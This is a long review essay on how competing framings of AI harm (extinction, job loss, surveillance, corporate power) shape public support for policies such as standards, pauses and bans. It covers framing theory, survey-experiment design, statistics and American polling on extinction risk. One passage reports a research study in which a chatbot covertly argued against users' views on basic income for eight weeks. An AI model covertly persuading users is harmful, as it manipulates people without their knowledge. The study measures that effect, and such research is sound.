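# How competing framings of AI harm shape public support for AI safety policies

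## What a frame is, and four accounts of AI harm

Framing is describing an issue so that one problem, one culprit and one kind of remedy stand out. Scholars of politics, psychology and social movements have studied it for half a century, on subjects including nuclear weapons, poverty and AIDS testing. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer case. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are building increasingly capable AI systems, and many people want governments to restrain those companies, for different reasons. Some think AI may wipe out humanity, some expect it to take their jobs, some expect it to help police, border guards and employers watch them, and some see it as the latest way for very rich companies to get richer at everyone else's expense.

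People's reasons for supporting AI regulation matter because the possible policies differ so much. A voter who has heard about extinction and a voter who has heard about layoffs may both tell a pollster that AI needs regulating but have quite different laws in mind. Researchers have begun to test this with survey experiments, in which they randomly assign people different texts about AI and compare their answers. Most of these experiments are recent and American, and campaign groups with a stake in the results ran many of them.

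### The parts of a frame

Benford and Snow (2000), in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, trace the idea of a frame to the sociologist Erving Goffman, who in 1974 described frames as "schemata of interpretation", the mental patterns that let people "locate, perceive, identify, and label" what goes on around them. For example, someone who sees two men wrestling on a lawn has to interpret it as a fight or a game before deciding whether to call the police. People use frames in this sense constantly, and no one has to create them deliberately.

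The communication scholar Robert Entman tied the idea more closely to deliberate messages. In *Framing* (1993), he defines framing as picking out some aspects of a situation and making them stand out in a text, in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, an explanation of its cause, a moral judgement and a treatment. In his example, American news during the cold war presented a foreign civil war as the problem and communist rebels as its cause, judged the rebels to be atheistic aggressors, and promoted American support for the other side as the treatment. What a frame leaves out matters as much as what it includes. Before the Gulf War, according to Entman, American news carried two remedies for Iraq's aggression: war soon, or sanctions first and war probably later. It left out negotiation, so few people heard a case for it.

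Benford and Snow study social movements, and they treat frames as something activists build together and argue over. Framing has three tasks. Diagnosis names the problem and says whom or what to blame. Prognosis proposes a remedy and a plan for achieving it. Motivation gives people a reason to act, which is a separate task because many people agree with a cause without acting on it. Entman's moral judgement is not a separate task here, because in practice assigning blame conveys it.

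The motivational task is difficult because some appeals weaken others. Benford's research on the American nuclear disarmament movement, which the review summarises, found that activists appealed to the severity of the threat, its urgency, the chance that action would work, and duty. The more they dwelt on how terrible and how close nuclear war was, the less able they themselves felt to prevent it. They compensated by appealing to duty. Anyone who warns that AI may kill everybody probably faces a similar trade-off.

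### The same facts in other words, or other facts

Scholars disagree about how much the word "framing" should cover. Druckman (2001) complained that the field lacked a consensus on what a framing effect is, and the main split, between two kinds of experiment, remains.

In the first kind, equivalence framing, people read the same facts in different words. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain. The other offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, which also comes to 200 lives on average. As Entman reports the result, 72% chose the certain programme. Kahneman and Tversky then described the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that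 nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. This time only 22% chose the certain programme. Only the wording had changed, so it must explain the 50-point swing.

Emphasis framing, the second kind, gives people different facts about the same issue. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) uses the example of homelessness. A politician can stress that it strips children of safe housing, or that it raises the cost of emergency shelters, and both may be true. A systematic review by Brugman and a colleague found that about nine in ten of the frames in political experiments were emphasis frames.

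Research on AI follows the same pattern. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, gave one group of participants five headlines, with short lead texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. A second group read about AI's current harms, a third about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. If the first group then rated AI as more dangerous than the control group did, the headlines might have changed how people weighed what they already knew, or they might have told people something new. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar (2016), in *The End of Framing as We Know it*, object to emphasis framing for this reason. When messages differ in content, an effect may come from one message being the better argument, and "framing" becomes another word for persuasion.

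A strict equivalence test about AI could use a survey of machine-learning researchers that Hoes and Gilardi mention. The median answer gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. An experimenter could tell half the participants about that 5% and the other half about the 95% chance of avoiding such an outcome. Studies seldom do this. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) is among the closest. It is a survey experiment on whether describing AI systems in human terms changes people's views of them. Participants answered questions, read a packet of material about AI, and answered again. The equivalence is still loose, because writing that a system "wants" something makes a claim about it.

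Emphasis experiments, the looser method, have a decent defence because they resemble real politics more closely. As Brugman points out, politicians and journalists choose which facts to stress all the time. Equivalent wordings also convey information beyond the facts they state. A speaker who says that two-thirds of voters back a policy, when she could have said that one-third oppose it, reveals which side she is on. Kahneman and Tversky's experiment used an imaginary disease, and Sahn, Stoker and Lerman, who study whether negative wording makes people worry more about real social problems, note that almost none of the political science research on framing has tried equivalent wordings on actual problems and their possible solutions. For AI, then, a "framing effect" nearly always means the joint effect of a new emphasis and new information. Measuring that joint effect is enough for a campaigner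 choosing a leaflet, but it is a weaker basis for claims about how people's minds work.

### Four accounts

No standard list of AI frames exists. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) distinguishes people who warn of an AI apocalypse, "accelerationists" who want AI built as fast as possible, and critical scholars who stress present harms such as surveillance, labour exploitation and racial bias. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes an earlier study of news coverage that used four narratives, including "immediate societal risks". Such broad categories combine the concerns of warehouse workers and privacy lawyers, though the two groups want different laws. Splitting up the present harms is more useful for studying which policies people support.

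| Account | Problem | Culprit | Remedy that follows most directly | Typical speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | People lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves, and may all die | Companies racing one another to build such systems | A pause, or an international slowdown | AI researchers, safety charities, some heads of AI companies |
| Labour | AI destroys jobs or makes them worse | Employers who replace staff, and the AI companies that profit | Bargaining rights, retraining, benefits, taxes on AI | Trade unions, pro-labour think tanks, mainly Democratic legislators |
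| Surveillance | Governments and firms use AI to watch, sort and control people | Police, border agencies, employers and their suppliers | A ban on particular uses, limits on collecting data | Civil liberties groups, migrants' advocates, journalists |
| Anti-capitalist | A few companies take resources and power from everyone else | Those companies, and the economic system that rewards them | Rejection, or taking control away from the companies | Critical scholars, left-wing activists, some opponents of data centres |

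The best-known sentence of the extinction account is in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Leading AI scientists and company heads signed it in May 2023. The statement compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war but names no culprit and proposes no policy, which is one reason so many people could sign it. Later versions are blunter. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and he faulted both companies where he had worked; Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reprints the message. Days later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI firms to slow down, according to Daily Sabah's *AI leaders call to slow development amid fears for humanity's future* (2026). Oddly,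 some of the most prominent people giving this account are also people it blames.

The labour account can blame either employers or AI itself. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* states, "Workers need countervailing power as employers deploy AI". The paper is part of a series from this think tank and the technology arm of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. It presents employers as the cause of harm and AI as their instrument. Representative Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) describes the danger as "the threat of mass unemployment caused by AI", a phrase that doesn't mention employers.

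Speakers who use the surveillance account tend to begin with the people being watched. The Tech Policy Press essay *The World Is Already Resisting AI* refers to "communities that are routinely surveilled, constrained, and spoken about" and includes the border between the United States and Mexico as one of its cases. In this account, a government agency is often to blame. This account has the least to do with how powerful the next AI model will be, because even an old, crude face-recognition system can do the damage.

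The launch text of the AI Resist List, a catalogue of protests that researchers, journalists and critical scholars put online in 2026, is a good example of the anti-capitalist account. In the text, as reproduced in beSpacific's *The AI Resist List*, the organisers call the leading AI companies "empires" that use AI "as cover to consolidate resources", and they attribute the course of AI to the "subjective decisions of a tiny elite". Some writers in this camp regard the extinction account as part of the problem. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue that company heads who warn of catastrophe are advertising, since a product that could end civilisation must be very powerful and therefore worth a great deal.

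Right-wing populists could use the same phrase about a tiny elite. They also hold that a handful of technology billionaires are remaking society without asking anybody, and the Republican senator Josh Hawley is a familiar example of the style. They object to who holds the power and what those people do to families, faith and the nation, not to private ownership or profit. Their remedies include lawsuits, protection for children and curbs on particular firms. Left and right agree on enough to sign joint texts. The signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Institute for Family Studies as well as Progressive Democrats of America and the AFL-CIO's technology institute. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which was written by campaigners, suggests a common root, which is that many people see AI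 as one more part of a system that already works against them, a grievance that can go left or right.

Real campaigns mix these accounts. Team Human's *#TeamHuman* petition, whose signatures the Center for AI Safety will deliver to lawmakers, is based on the claim that humanity is losing control of AI. The same page also mentions scams, deepfakes, surveillance and artists who must compete with copies of themselves.

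### Four policies

Four positions recur in the polling and the campaigns. *Mandatory standards* are legally required safety and security measures for the most capable AI systems, which allow development to continue. A *pause* is a temporary halt to developing systems more capable than today's. A *ban* is a prohibition with no end date on a kind of AI system, a use of AI or data centres (the warehouses of computers on which AI runs). *Rejection* is opposition to AI itself, or to its physical expansion, however it is regulated.

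Campaign language is looser than this. The "global slowdown" in the Team Human petition goes further than standards but stops short of a pause. Luccioni and LaCroix report that New York State, San Francisco and Thailand have halted the construction of data centres. Like a pause, these measures are temporary, but they apply only to construction, so companies can still train better models elsewhere. "Resistance" is vaguer still. HIIG's *AI resistance* (2025), an article from a Berlin research institute, uses the word for artists who corrupt the data that AI companies train on, for striking screenwriters and for street protests. Some of the people involved want rules for AI, while others want it gone.

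Rejection also differs from the other three accounts because it is an attitude with no obvious matching law. Moore, Petrucci and Muldoon (2025), in *AI regulation in the EU and the world of work*, complain that legislation on AI leaves no opening for "outright rejection, nor abolition". Survey respondents who reject AI must therefore choose the closest option, perhaps a ban or a pause. What they reject may also be unclear. Luccioni and LaCroix describe placards at anti-AI protests that show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for the water that chatbots use, so a ban on "AI" could mean a ban on any of these technologies.

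### From a frame to a policy

Benford and Snow report that diagnosis "tends to constrain" the remedies that seem reasonable, though they say this needs more research. A stronger claim would not fit the facts, because the fear that AI will take people's jobs led to at least five remedies in American politics within a few years.

Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona wants retraining, and supporters' letters in his *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) praise the bill for using a tax on big technology companies to fund job training and a stronger safety net. Casar's bill, which comes closest to the old idea of a robot tax, would tax AI tokens, the small chunks of text that AI models process. The money would pay for housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care, among other things, according to Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026). Senator Ron Wyden would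 double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps, as CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* reported in October 2026. The Economic Policy Institute favors collective bargaining. Hollywood's screenwriters went furthest, striking for 148 days in 2023 with demands that included a contractual ban on using AI to write or rewrite scripts.

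Each remedy depends on a belief beyond the fear of losing jobs to AI. Retraining makes sense if there will be other jobs to train for, and longer benefits make sense if the layoffs are temporary. A token tax assumes that AI will keep spreading and earning money, so the people who proposed it have little reason to stop AI. The writers' demand assumed that a union could still stop AI, at least in one industry. Unions disagree about this, and *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) describes leaders who embrace AI and members who push back.

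The extinction account leaves the same gap. *The Stories We Govern By* lists both technical alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) and global containment among the remedies that the account's proponents favour. Companies can do alignment research while continuing to develop AI, as several company heads who signed the 2023 statement did.

That gap matters to campaigners. Trippenbach and colleagues advise people worried about catastrophe to talk to the public about jobs and children instead, expecting the resulting concern to create demand for laws that reduce AI's risks in general, including catastrophic ones. This works only if people who fear for their jobs want a safety law for the most powerful AI systems, and they may instead want a year of unemployment benefit.

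## How a frame changes opinion, and how experiments measure it

The advice to talk about jobs instead of extinction assumes that a message can change which worry determines a person's view of a policy. Political scientists usually explain such changes with the expectancy value model. In this model, a person holds several considerations about a policy, each with a value (how strongly it counts for or against the policy) and a weight (how much it matters to her when she answers). Her attitude is the sum of each value multiplied by its weight, and a frame mostly changes the weights.

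### A worked case

Suppose a pollster asks a voter whether she supports an AI pause. She thinks a pause would make extinction less likely (+2) and protect jobs (+1). She also thinks it would let China get ahead (−2) and delay some convenient tools (−1). She rarely thinks about extinction, so it starts with a weight of 0.1. Then she reads a message about extinction, and later a reply about China.

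| Consideration | Value | Weight at first | Weight after the extinction message | Weight after the reply about China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | +2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Jobs | +1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Falling behind China | −2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Lost convenience | −1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **Attitude to a pause** | | **−0.4** | **+0.4** | **−0.1** |

The first attitude is (0.1 × 2) + (0.3 × 1) − (0.3 × 2) − (0.3 × 1) = −0.4, and the other two are calculated the same way. The extinction message gave the voter no new information, since she already believed that a pause would reduce the risk. It made her think about the risk more, and she moved from mild opposition to mild support. The reply about China then reversed most of that shift. A poll that recorded only "support" or "oppose" would show her changing her mind twice, though none of her values changed. It would also miss that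 extinction still carries three times its original weight.

A message can also change the value a voter gives a consideration. A campaigner might convince the voter that the pause would bind China too, so that falling behind no longer worries her. If that value rises from −2 to 0 and her weights stay the same, her attitude becomes +0.2. Or he might tell her something new. In *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* (2017), the political scientist Alexander Coppock models emphasis frames as changing the weights of existing considerations, and information as adding new considerations. In his model, the weights need not add up to one, because a message may also make someone pay more attention to the whole question. Suppose the voter learns that some heads of AI companies want a slowdown themselves, and she gives that fact a value of +2 and a weight of 0.4. Her attitude rises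 from −0.4 to +0.4, the same as after the extinction message.

The claim that talk of extinction lowers concern about harms AI is causing now depends partly on whether the weights must add up to one. If they must, any weight extinction gains comes from other issues, and in the table the weight on jobs falls by a third. If total attention can grow, the weight on jobs need not fall. Only an experiment such as Hoes and Gilardi's can show which is true.

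### When frames compete

Most framing experiments don't present an opposing argument, such as one about China. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman set out to address this in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). In their theory, a consideration affects people's opinions only if it is stored in memory and comes to mind. For people who are thinking carefully, it must also seem relevant to the question. Repeating a frame helps it come to mind but does little to make it seem relevant. Opposing frames prompt people to think about relevance, so competition should favour convincing frames over frequently repeated ones.

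Chong and Druckman measured the strength of each frame beforehand by asking a separate group how effective it seemed. In one experiment, about a proposal to limit urban growth, preserving open space was a strong frame in favour and economic cost a strong frame against. The weaker frames appealed to a sense of community and to doubts about whether voters were competent to decide. Participants received different combinations of frames, sometimes with a frame repeated. A strong frame moved opinion, while a weak one did little even when people saw it twice. When a weak frame opposed a strong one, it sometimes pushed people further towards the strong frame's side. Strong frames on opposite sides largely cancelled each other out.

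One-sided tests therefore overstate effects. In the invented case, an experiment that stopped after the extinction message would measure a gain of 0.8, but after one decent reply the gain is 0.3. Real studies show the same pattern. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions overall, but small ones in the more realistic studies where frames competed.

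When Chong and Druckman separated opposing messages by days or weeks in later experiments, most people gave the latest message the most weight because the earlier one had faded. But people who thought hard about the issue when they first encountered it tended to keep their first opinion. So an opponent who makes the China argument in the last week before a vote has an advantage over one who makes it alongside the campaign for a pause.

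The theory doesn't explain what makes a frame strong. Asking people to rate frames in advance avoids defining the strong frame as whichever one wins, but the ratings don't show why people find the open-space frame convincing and the community frame unconvincing. Researchers therefore have to run experiments to find out whether a frame about extinction beats one about China, or whether one about jobs beats both.

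### How large the effects are, and how long they last

By convention, a medium-sized effect is about half a standard deviation, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. An effect that size would be very large in politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a chatbot openly argued against people's views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody. A single conversation moved those views by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no version of the question.

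The other half of the experiment shows that little of this may carry over outside a survey. Velez and his co-authors recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot they had built. For eight weeks, one group's version quietly argued against the user's view of basic income whenever there was an opening. This moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point. Four in ten of these users never came across the subject, and those who did saw a median of 54 words about it per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Even among people who heard the arguments, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations.

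Survey experiments on AI policy resemble the open conversation because researchers pay respondents to read a text about AI and ask them about it minutes later, whereas campaigners have to reach people who are looking at something else. The tenfold gap comes from one issue and one chatbot, so the ratio need not be the same for a leaflet about extinction, but the gap should be in the same direction.

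Political advertising gives a lower benchmark. Coppock and two colleagues tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 American presidential campaign in 59 randomised experiments. According to *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, the average advertisement moved a candidate's favourability by 0.056 points on a five-point scale and vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, and the researchers could not distinguish the effect on vote choice from zero. Most voters already knew what they thought of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. Far fewer have a settled view of a pause in AI development, so messages about AI can probably change opinion more. Velez and colleagues chose basic income for much the same reason, and they expect smaller effects on polarised issues. If AI becomes a partisan issue, earlier experiments will overstate how much messages change opinion.

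Changing behaviour is harder still, and Amsalem and Zoizner found that framing had negligible effects on it. Most studies of public opinion on AI do not ask about behaviour. *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a 2025 review by Dreksler, Law and colleagues, draws on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies. The vast majority of these questions ask what people believe or judge, not what they feel or do. A rise in stated support for a ban is weak evidence of whether anyone will write to a senator.

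How quickly effects fade also varies widely. Coppock describes an earlier experiment in which news stories in favour of regulating hog farms raised support by 24 points compared with stories against it, and the gap was 25 points three weeks later. In another, news that presented European politics as a game of strategy raised cynicism by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, but the effect had almost disappeared a week later. To get a more general answer, Coppock ran 18 experiments in which he surveyed people again about ten days after they had read something. On average, about half of the effect measured in the first survey remained, and the effects of information lasted longer than those of framing.

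The weighting model suggests why. The weights people give to different considerations drift back as they turn to other news, whereas a new fact may stay with them. A message that tells people something they did not know about AI should therefore have a longer-lasting effect than one that reminds them to worry. Coppock's estimate may overstate the effects of persuasion in general. He picked many of his experiments because the originals produced large immediate effects, and most of his participants came from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks.

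Repetition slows the fading of a message's effect. In *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion*, 2,588 people read either one or three messages about climate change. Three messages were initially no more persuasive than one, but a week later durability was 83% for three messages and 32% for one. After eight weeks the difference had gone, and only 6% to 8% of people remained persuaded. *Dynamic Persuasion*, which covers partisan media, estimates that the effect of a single short article or video clip lasts up to a week. Campaigners who hear that a message about AI "works" should ask when its effect was measured. Battiston and colleagues' study of AI and jobs included a follow-up survey.

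### Six designs

Researchers and campaigners test messages in several ways that answer different questions, but they often describe all the results as showing that a message is effective.

| Design | What respondents do | What it can show | What it can't show by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised text with a control group | Read one of several texts, or none, then answer questions | How much a text changes answers on average | Whether the change lasts or survives a reply |
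| Before-and-after survey | Answer, read or watch something, answer again | Who shifts, and by how much | Whether the text caused the shift |
| MaxDiff | Repeatedly pick the most and least compelling item from a small set | A ranking of messages | Whether any of the messages changes minds |
| Split question wording | Answer one of two versions of a question | How much the answer depends on the wording | Which version captures what people really think |
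| Dial-tested focus group | Turn a dial while watching a speech or advertisement, then discuss it | Which moments people like or dislike, and their reasons | How common the reaction is in the population |
| Conjoint | Choose between policies whose features vary at random | How much each feature adds or subtracts | How many people would support the policy in a yes-or-no vote |

Random assignment lets researchers identify cause. It makes the groups alike, apart from chance, in age, party, prior worry about AI and everything else, so any remaining difference in opinion must come from the text. Researchers should also check that people took in the text. In the advertising experiments, 91% to 96% of people who watched a campaign advertisement recalled seeing one, compared with 2% to 4% of the control group, according to *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*.

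When people answer a survey before and after watching a video about AI harm, their answers may change because the first question made them think, or because they can tell what the video was for. A control group that answers twice without watching the video accounts for the first of these but not the second. If support for a pause in AI development rises by 9 points among viewers and by 4 points in the control group, the video's estimated effect is 5 points.

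MaxDiff is popular with campaigners because it ranks dozens of messages cheaply. The campaign group Seismic used it to test messages about AI. Its scores are relative, so one message will rank first even if all of them are weak. People also tend to pick statements they already agree with. "AI companies should not harm children" might beat every other message without changing support for any particular law.

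Conjoint experiments are closer to the choices that legislators face. Respondents might compare two versions of a pause that differ in length, in who enforces them and in whether China takes part. A computer draws these features at random for each pair. If people choose the versions that include China 60% of the time and the versions without it 40% of the time, Chinese participation raises the chance that a version is chosen by 20 percentage points, averaged across all the lengths and enforcers in the experiment. This does not show that a majority supports any version, because someone who opposes every pause still has to pick one of the two. To measure support, researchers also have to ask respondents whether they would support the version they picked.

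### How much of a difference is chance

Suppose that 55% of a control group supports a pause and that 61% of the people who read an extinction message do. The difference is 6 points, but another sample would have given a slightly different figure. The standard error measures how much the difference would typically vary from sample to sample. With *n* people in each group it is

√(0.55 × 0.45 / *n* + 0.61 × 0.39 / *n*).

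With 500 people per group, the standard error is about 3.1 points. Researchers usually report a margin of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result, because if they repeated the study many times, about 95% of such ranges would contain the true difference. The result here is therefore 6 plus or minus 6 points, so the message may have had no effect or may have moved support by 12 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many people. With 3,000 people per group, the result is 6 plus or minus 2.5 points, and the researchers can be fairly confident that the message had an effect.

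Campaigners care most about how frames compare with each other, and the same arithmetic makes those comparisons harder to establish. Say an extinction message produces 61% support and a jobs message 58%. With 500 people per group, the difference is 3 plus or minus 6 points, which is too uncertain to show which message works better. With 3,000 per group it is 3 plus or minus 2.5, which is barely enough. Claims about subgroups have the same problem. If a third of each group of 3,000 are Republicans, the margin of error on the difference between messages among Republicans is more than 4 points.

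Asking people about a pause before they read anything can help, because the researcher can then adjust for each person's initial opinion. If first and second answers correlate at 0.8, the margin of error falls by 40%, from about 6 points to 3.7 with 500 people per group. Getting the same precision by adding respondents would require nearly tripling the sample. However, the first question may reveal the subject of the study, and some people will repeat their first answer to look consistent.

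Small studies also exaggerate the effects they detect. Suppose a message truly raises support by 3 points. With 500 people per group, a researcher will find a statistically significant increase only if her estimate exceeds 6 points, which will happen about one time in six. Any significant increase she finds will therefore be at least double the true effect. If she publishes only those results, readers will conclude that the message is powerful.

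Testing many things at once makes this worse. An experiment with four messages and five policies involves 20 comparisons. If none of the messages has any effect, and the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one looks significant at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Selective reporting could have exaggerated the effects in the advertising experiments, where the average effect on favourability was 0.056 points but the largest weekly estimate was 0.432, nearly eight times as big. *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* notes that keeping only the significant results would leave a handful that look large.

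The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 comparisons each must reach 0.25%. Holm's method is less strict. It holds the strongest result to 5% divided by 20, the next strongest to 5% divided by 19, and so on until one fails. Velez and colleagues used Holm's method when they tested whether their users had noticed the covert persuasion. Those users were more likely to rate the chatbot as trying to persuade them, by 0.128 standard deviations. Without correction, the probability of a difference that large arising by chance was about 0.5%. With Holm's correction it was 4.9%, just under the 5% threshold.

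A reader of an AI poll can do a rough version of this without software if she knows how many messages and outcomes the researchers tested and whether they registered their predictions before collecting the data. A campaign group that reports one winning message from a long list usually provides neither piece of information.

### Guessing the purpose, and having heard it before

A large sample and Holm's method don't correct for respondents giving the answer they think the researcher wants. Someone who reads five paragraphs on how AI could kill everyone and is then asked about pausing AI can guess what the study is about. In the basic income experiment, participants rated the chatbot 1.55 standard deviations higher on trying to persuade them in the open conversation than in a chat about autumn.

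Participants can notice a study's purpose without going along with it, and researchers have a few ways to tell whether they did. One is to run a later survey that contains only the questions, since the pressure to please should have lifted by then. The half of the effect that Coppock still found after ten days is therefore hard to attribute to politeness. He also worried that people might simply remember what they thought he wanted to hear, so in one study he gave half the participants an additional opinion article to obscure the purpose, which made a negligible difference. Researchers can also compare two persuasive texts instead of comparing one with no text. Readers of an extinction text and a jobs text feel similar pressure to agree that AI needs restraining, so a difference between their answers is better evidence that the framing changed their opinions.

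Prior exposure has the opposite effect, making messages look weaker than they are. If people in the control group have already heard the message on the news, the experiment measures the effect of hearing it again. Suppose a warning raises support for a pause by 10 points among people hearing it for the first time and does nothing for anyone else. If 60% of respondents have already heard it, the experiment will show an effect of 4 points. That is the right figure for a campaigner deciding whether to send the warning out now, but a poor estimate of how much such warnings have changed public opinion over the years.

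This is a serious difficulty for AI because the amount of news has changed so much. Respondents in early 2023 were much less likely to have heard an AI company's own staff warn of extinction than respondents in autumn 2026, after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call to slow down. The same text could have a smaller effect in 2026 without being less persuasive. Dreksler and colleagues warn that survey results on AI depend heavily on timing as well as on wording and sampling, and they list the lack of high-quality tracking studies among the field's main gaps. Without such studies, a researcher who finds that an extinction message no longer changes opinion can't easily tell whether people have come to reject it or already believe it. If they already believe it, support in the control group should have risen, but a rise would be weak evidence because so much else has happened in AI over the same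 period.

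## Framing AI as an extinction risk

The one-sentence statement that first brought the extinction account to a wide public asked for very little. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the statement's signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose companies were building the technology. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a poll of 1,001 American voters, taken two months after the statement, in which 70% endorsed the same sentence.

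The writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky went much further than the 2023 statement, which left out a remedy. In spring 2023 he argued in *Time* for shutting down AI development. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached the *New York Times* best-seller list within three weeks. The title implies their remedy. If superhuman AI kills everyone no matter who builds it, better companies and more careful engineers won't help, and the only safe course is for nobody to build it.

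The warnings of September 2026 came from inside the AI companies. Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that Coxon accused Anthropic of "gambling with our lives" when he left the company. Altman and Elon Musk supported Amodei's proposal that the leading American companies cooperate on slowing down, but President Trump dismissed the danger. In a little over three years, the extinction framing had gone from a one-sentence statement that almost anyone could sign to a proposal with powerful opponents.

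### How many people accept the risk

Public First, a London firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. Asked about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 17% said that it was "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, while 22% saw a very small risk or none.

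The total depends heavily on the word "moderate", which could mean a 2% chance to one person and a 40% chance to another. Other pollsters have used stricter questions. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that asked whether extinction was likely. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of such risks, asks people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years, without mentioning AI, and counts those who name it. Otto's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the latest result. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a looser measure, concern about a threat to human survival, which people can feel even if they consider the threat unlikely.

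| Question | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which three events are most likely to cause human extinction? | Latest of the Observatory's four surveys | 24% name AI |
| Is AI likely to cause human extinction? | May–June 2026 | 27% say it is |
| How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | September 2026 | 37% say significant or almost certain, 63% at least moderate |
| How concerned are you about a threat to human survival? | September 2026 | 73% are concerned |

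Most Americans worry about extinction, but far fewer expect it. Both groups have probably grown. The share naming AI as an extinction risk in the Observatory's surveys was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023 and 15% in April 2024. Otto calls the method rough because some participants don't take the questions seriously, but that flaw affected every round, so it shouldn't have produced a steady rise.

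Most of the growth in concern may have come from liberals. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. In Politico's poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. The gap is wider for AI's risks in general, which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans call very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Extinction risk now seems less likely to stay out of party politics than it did in 2023, though most Trump voters still see at least a moderate risk.

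### What exposure does

The Observatory first tested extinction messages on 500 American and Dutch participants, in ten surveys of 50 people. Each person estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, read an article or watched a video about the danger, and then estimated the chance again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised it more than articles did. There was no control group, so the messages may not account for the full 6.8-point increase. The Observatory recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. A commenter on the study warned that 74% of Prolific's users had preferred Joe Biden to Trump, and that the Observatory had not weighted its sample to correct for this.

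A follow-up in April 2023, reported in the Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News*, compared individual news items, again with 50 people for each. Yudkowsky's article in *Time* raised the average estimate most, by 11 points. Items from CNN and CNBC raised it by 9, and a Fox News article and a second, less drastic *Time* article raised it by about 4. The Observatory suggests that people change their estimates more when they trust the outlet, and more than 80% of participants trusted *Time*, CNN and CNBC, compared with a little under 60% for Fox. But the two *Time* articles had very different effects, and a Fox video raised estimates by about 8 points, as much as an item from *The Economist*. With groups this small, chance could account for much of the ranking.

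In March 2026, as part of a later study, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on the book. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions. Of the roughly 180 people there, 89 completed surveys before and after the event. They picked one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded.

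The headline result, a rise in the median estimate from 50% to 70%, overstates the change. Those figures are the midpoints of two neighbouring ranges, 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median jumps by 20 points when the middle person in the ranking moves up one range. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. Even the starting median was ten times the 5% median among AI researchers, though the researchers' question did not include the assumption about unimpeded companies. People who attend a talk called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are unusual, and Soares had written the book, given the talk and co-written the study.

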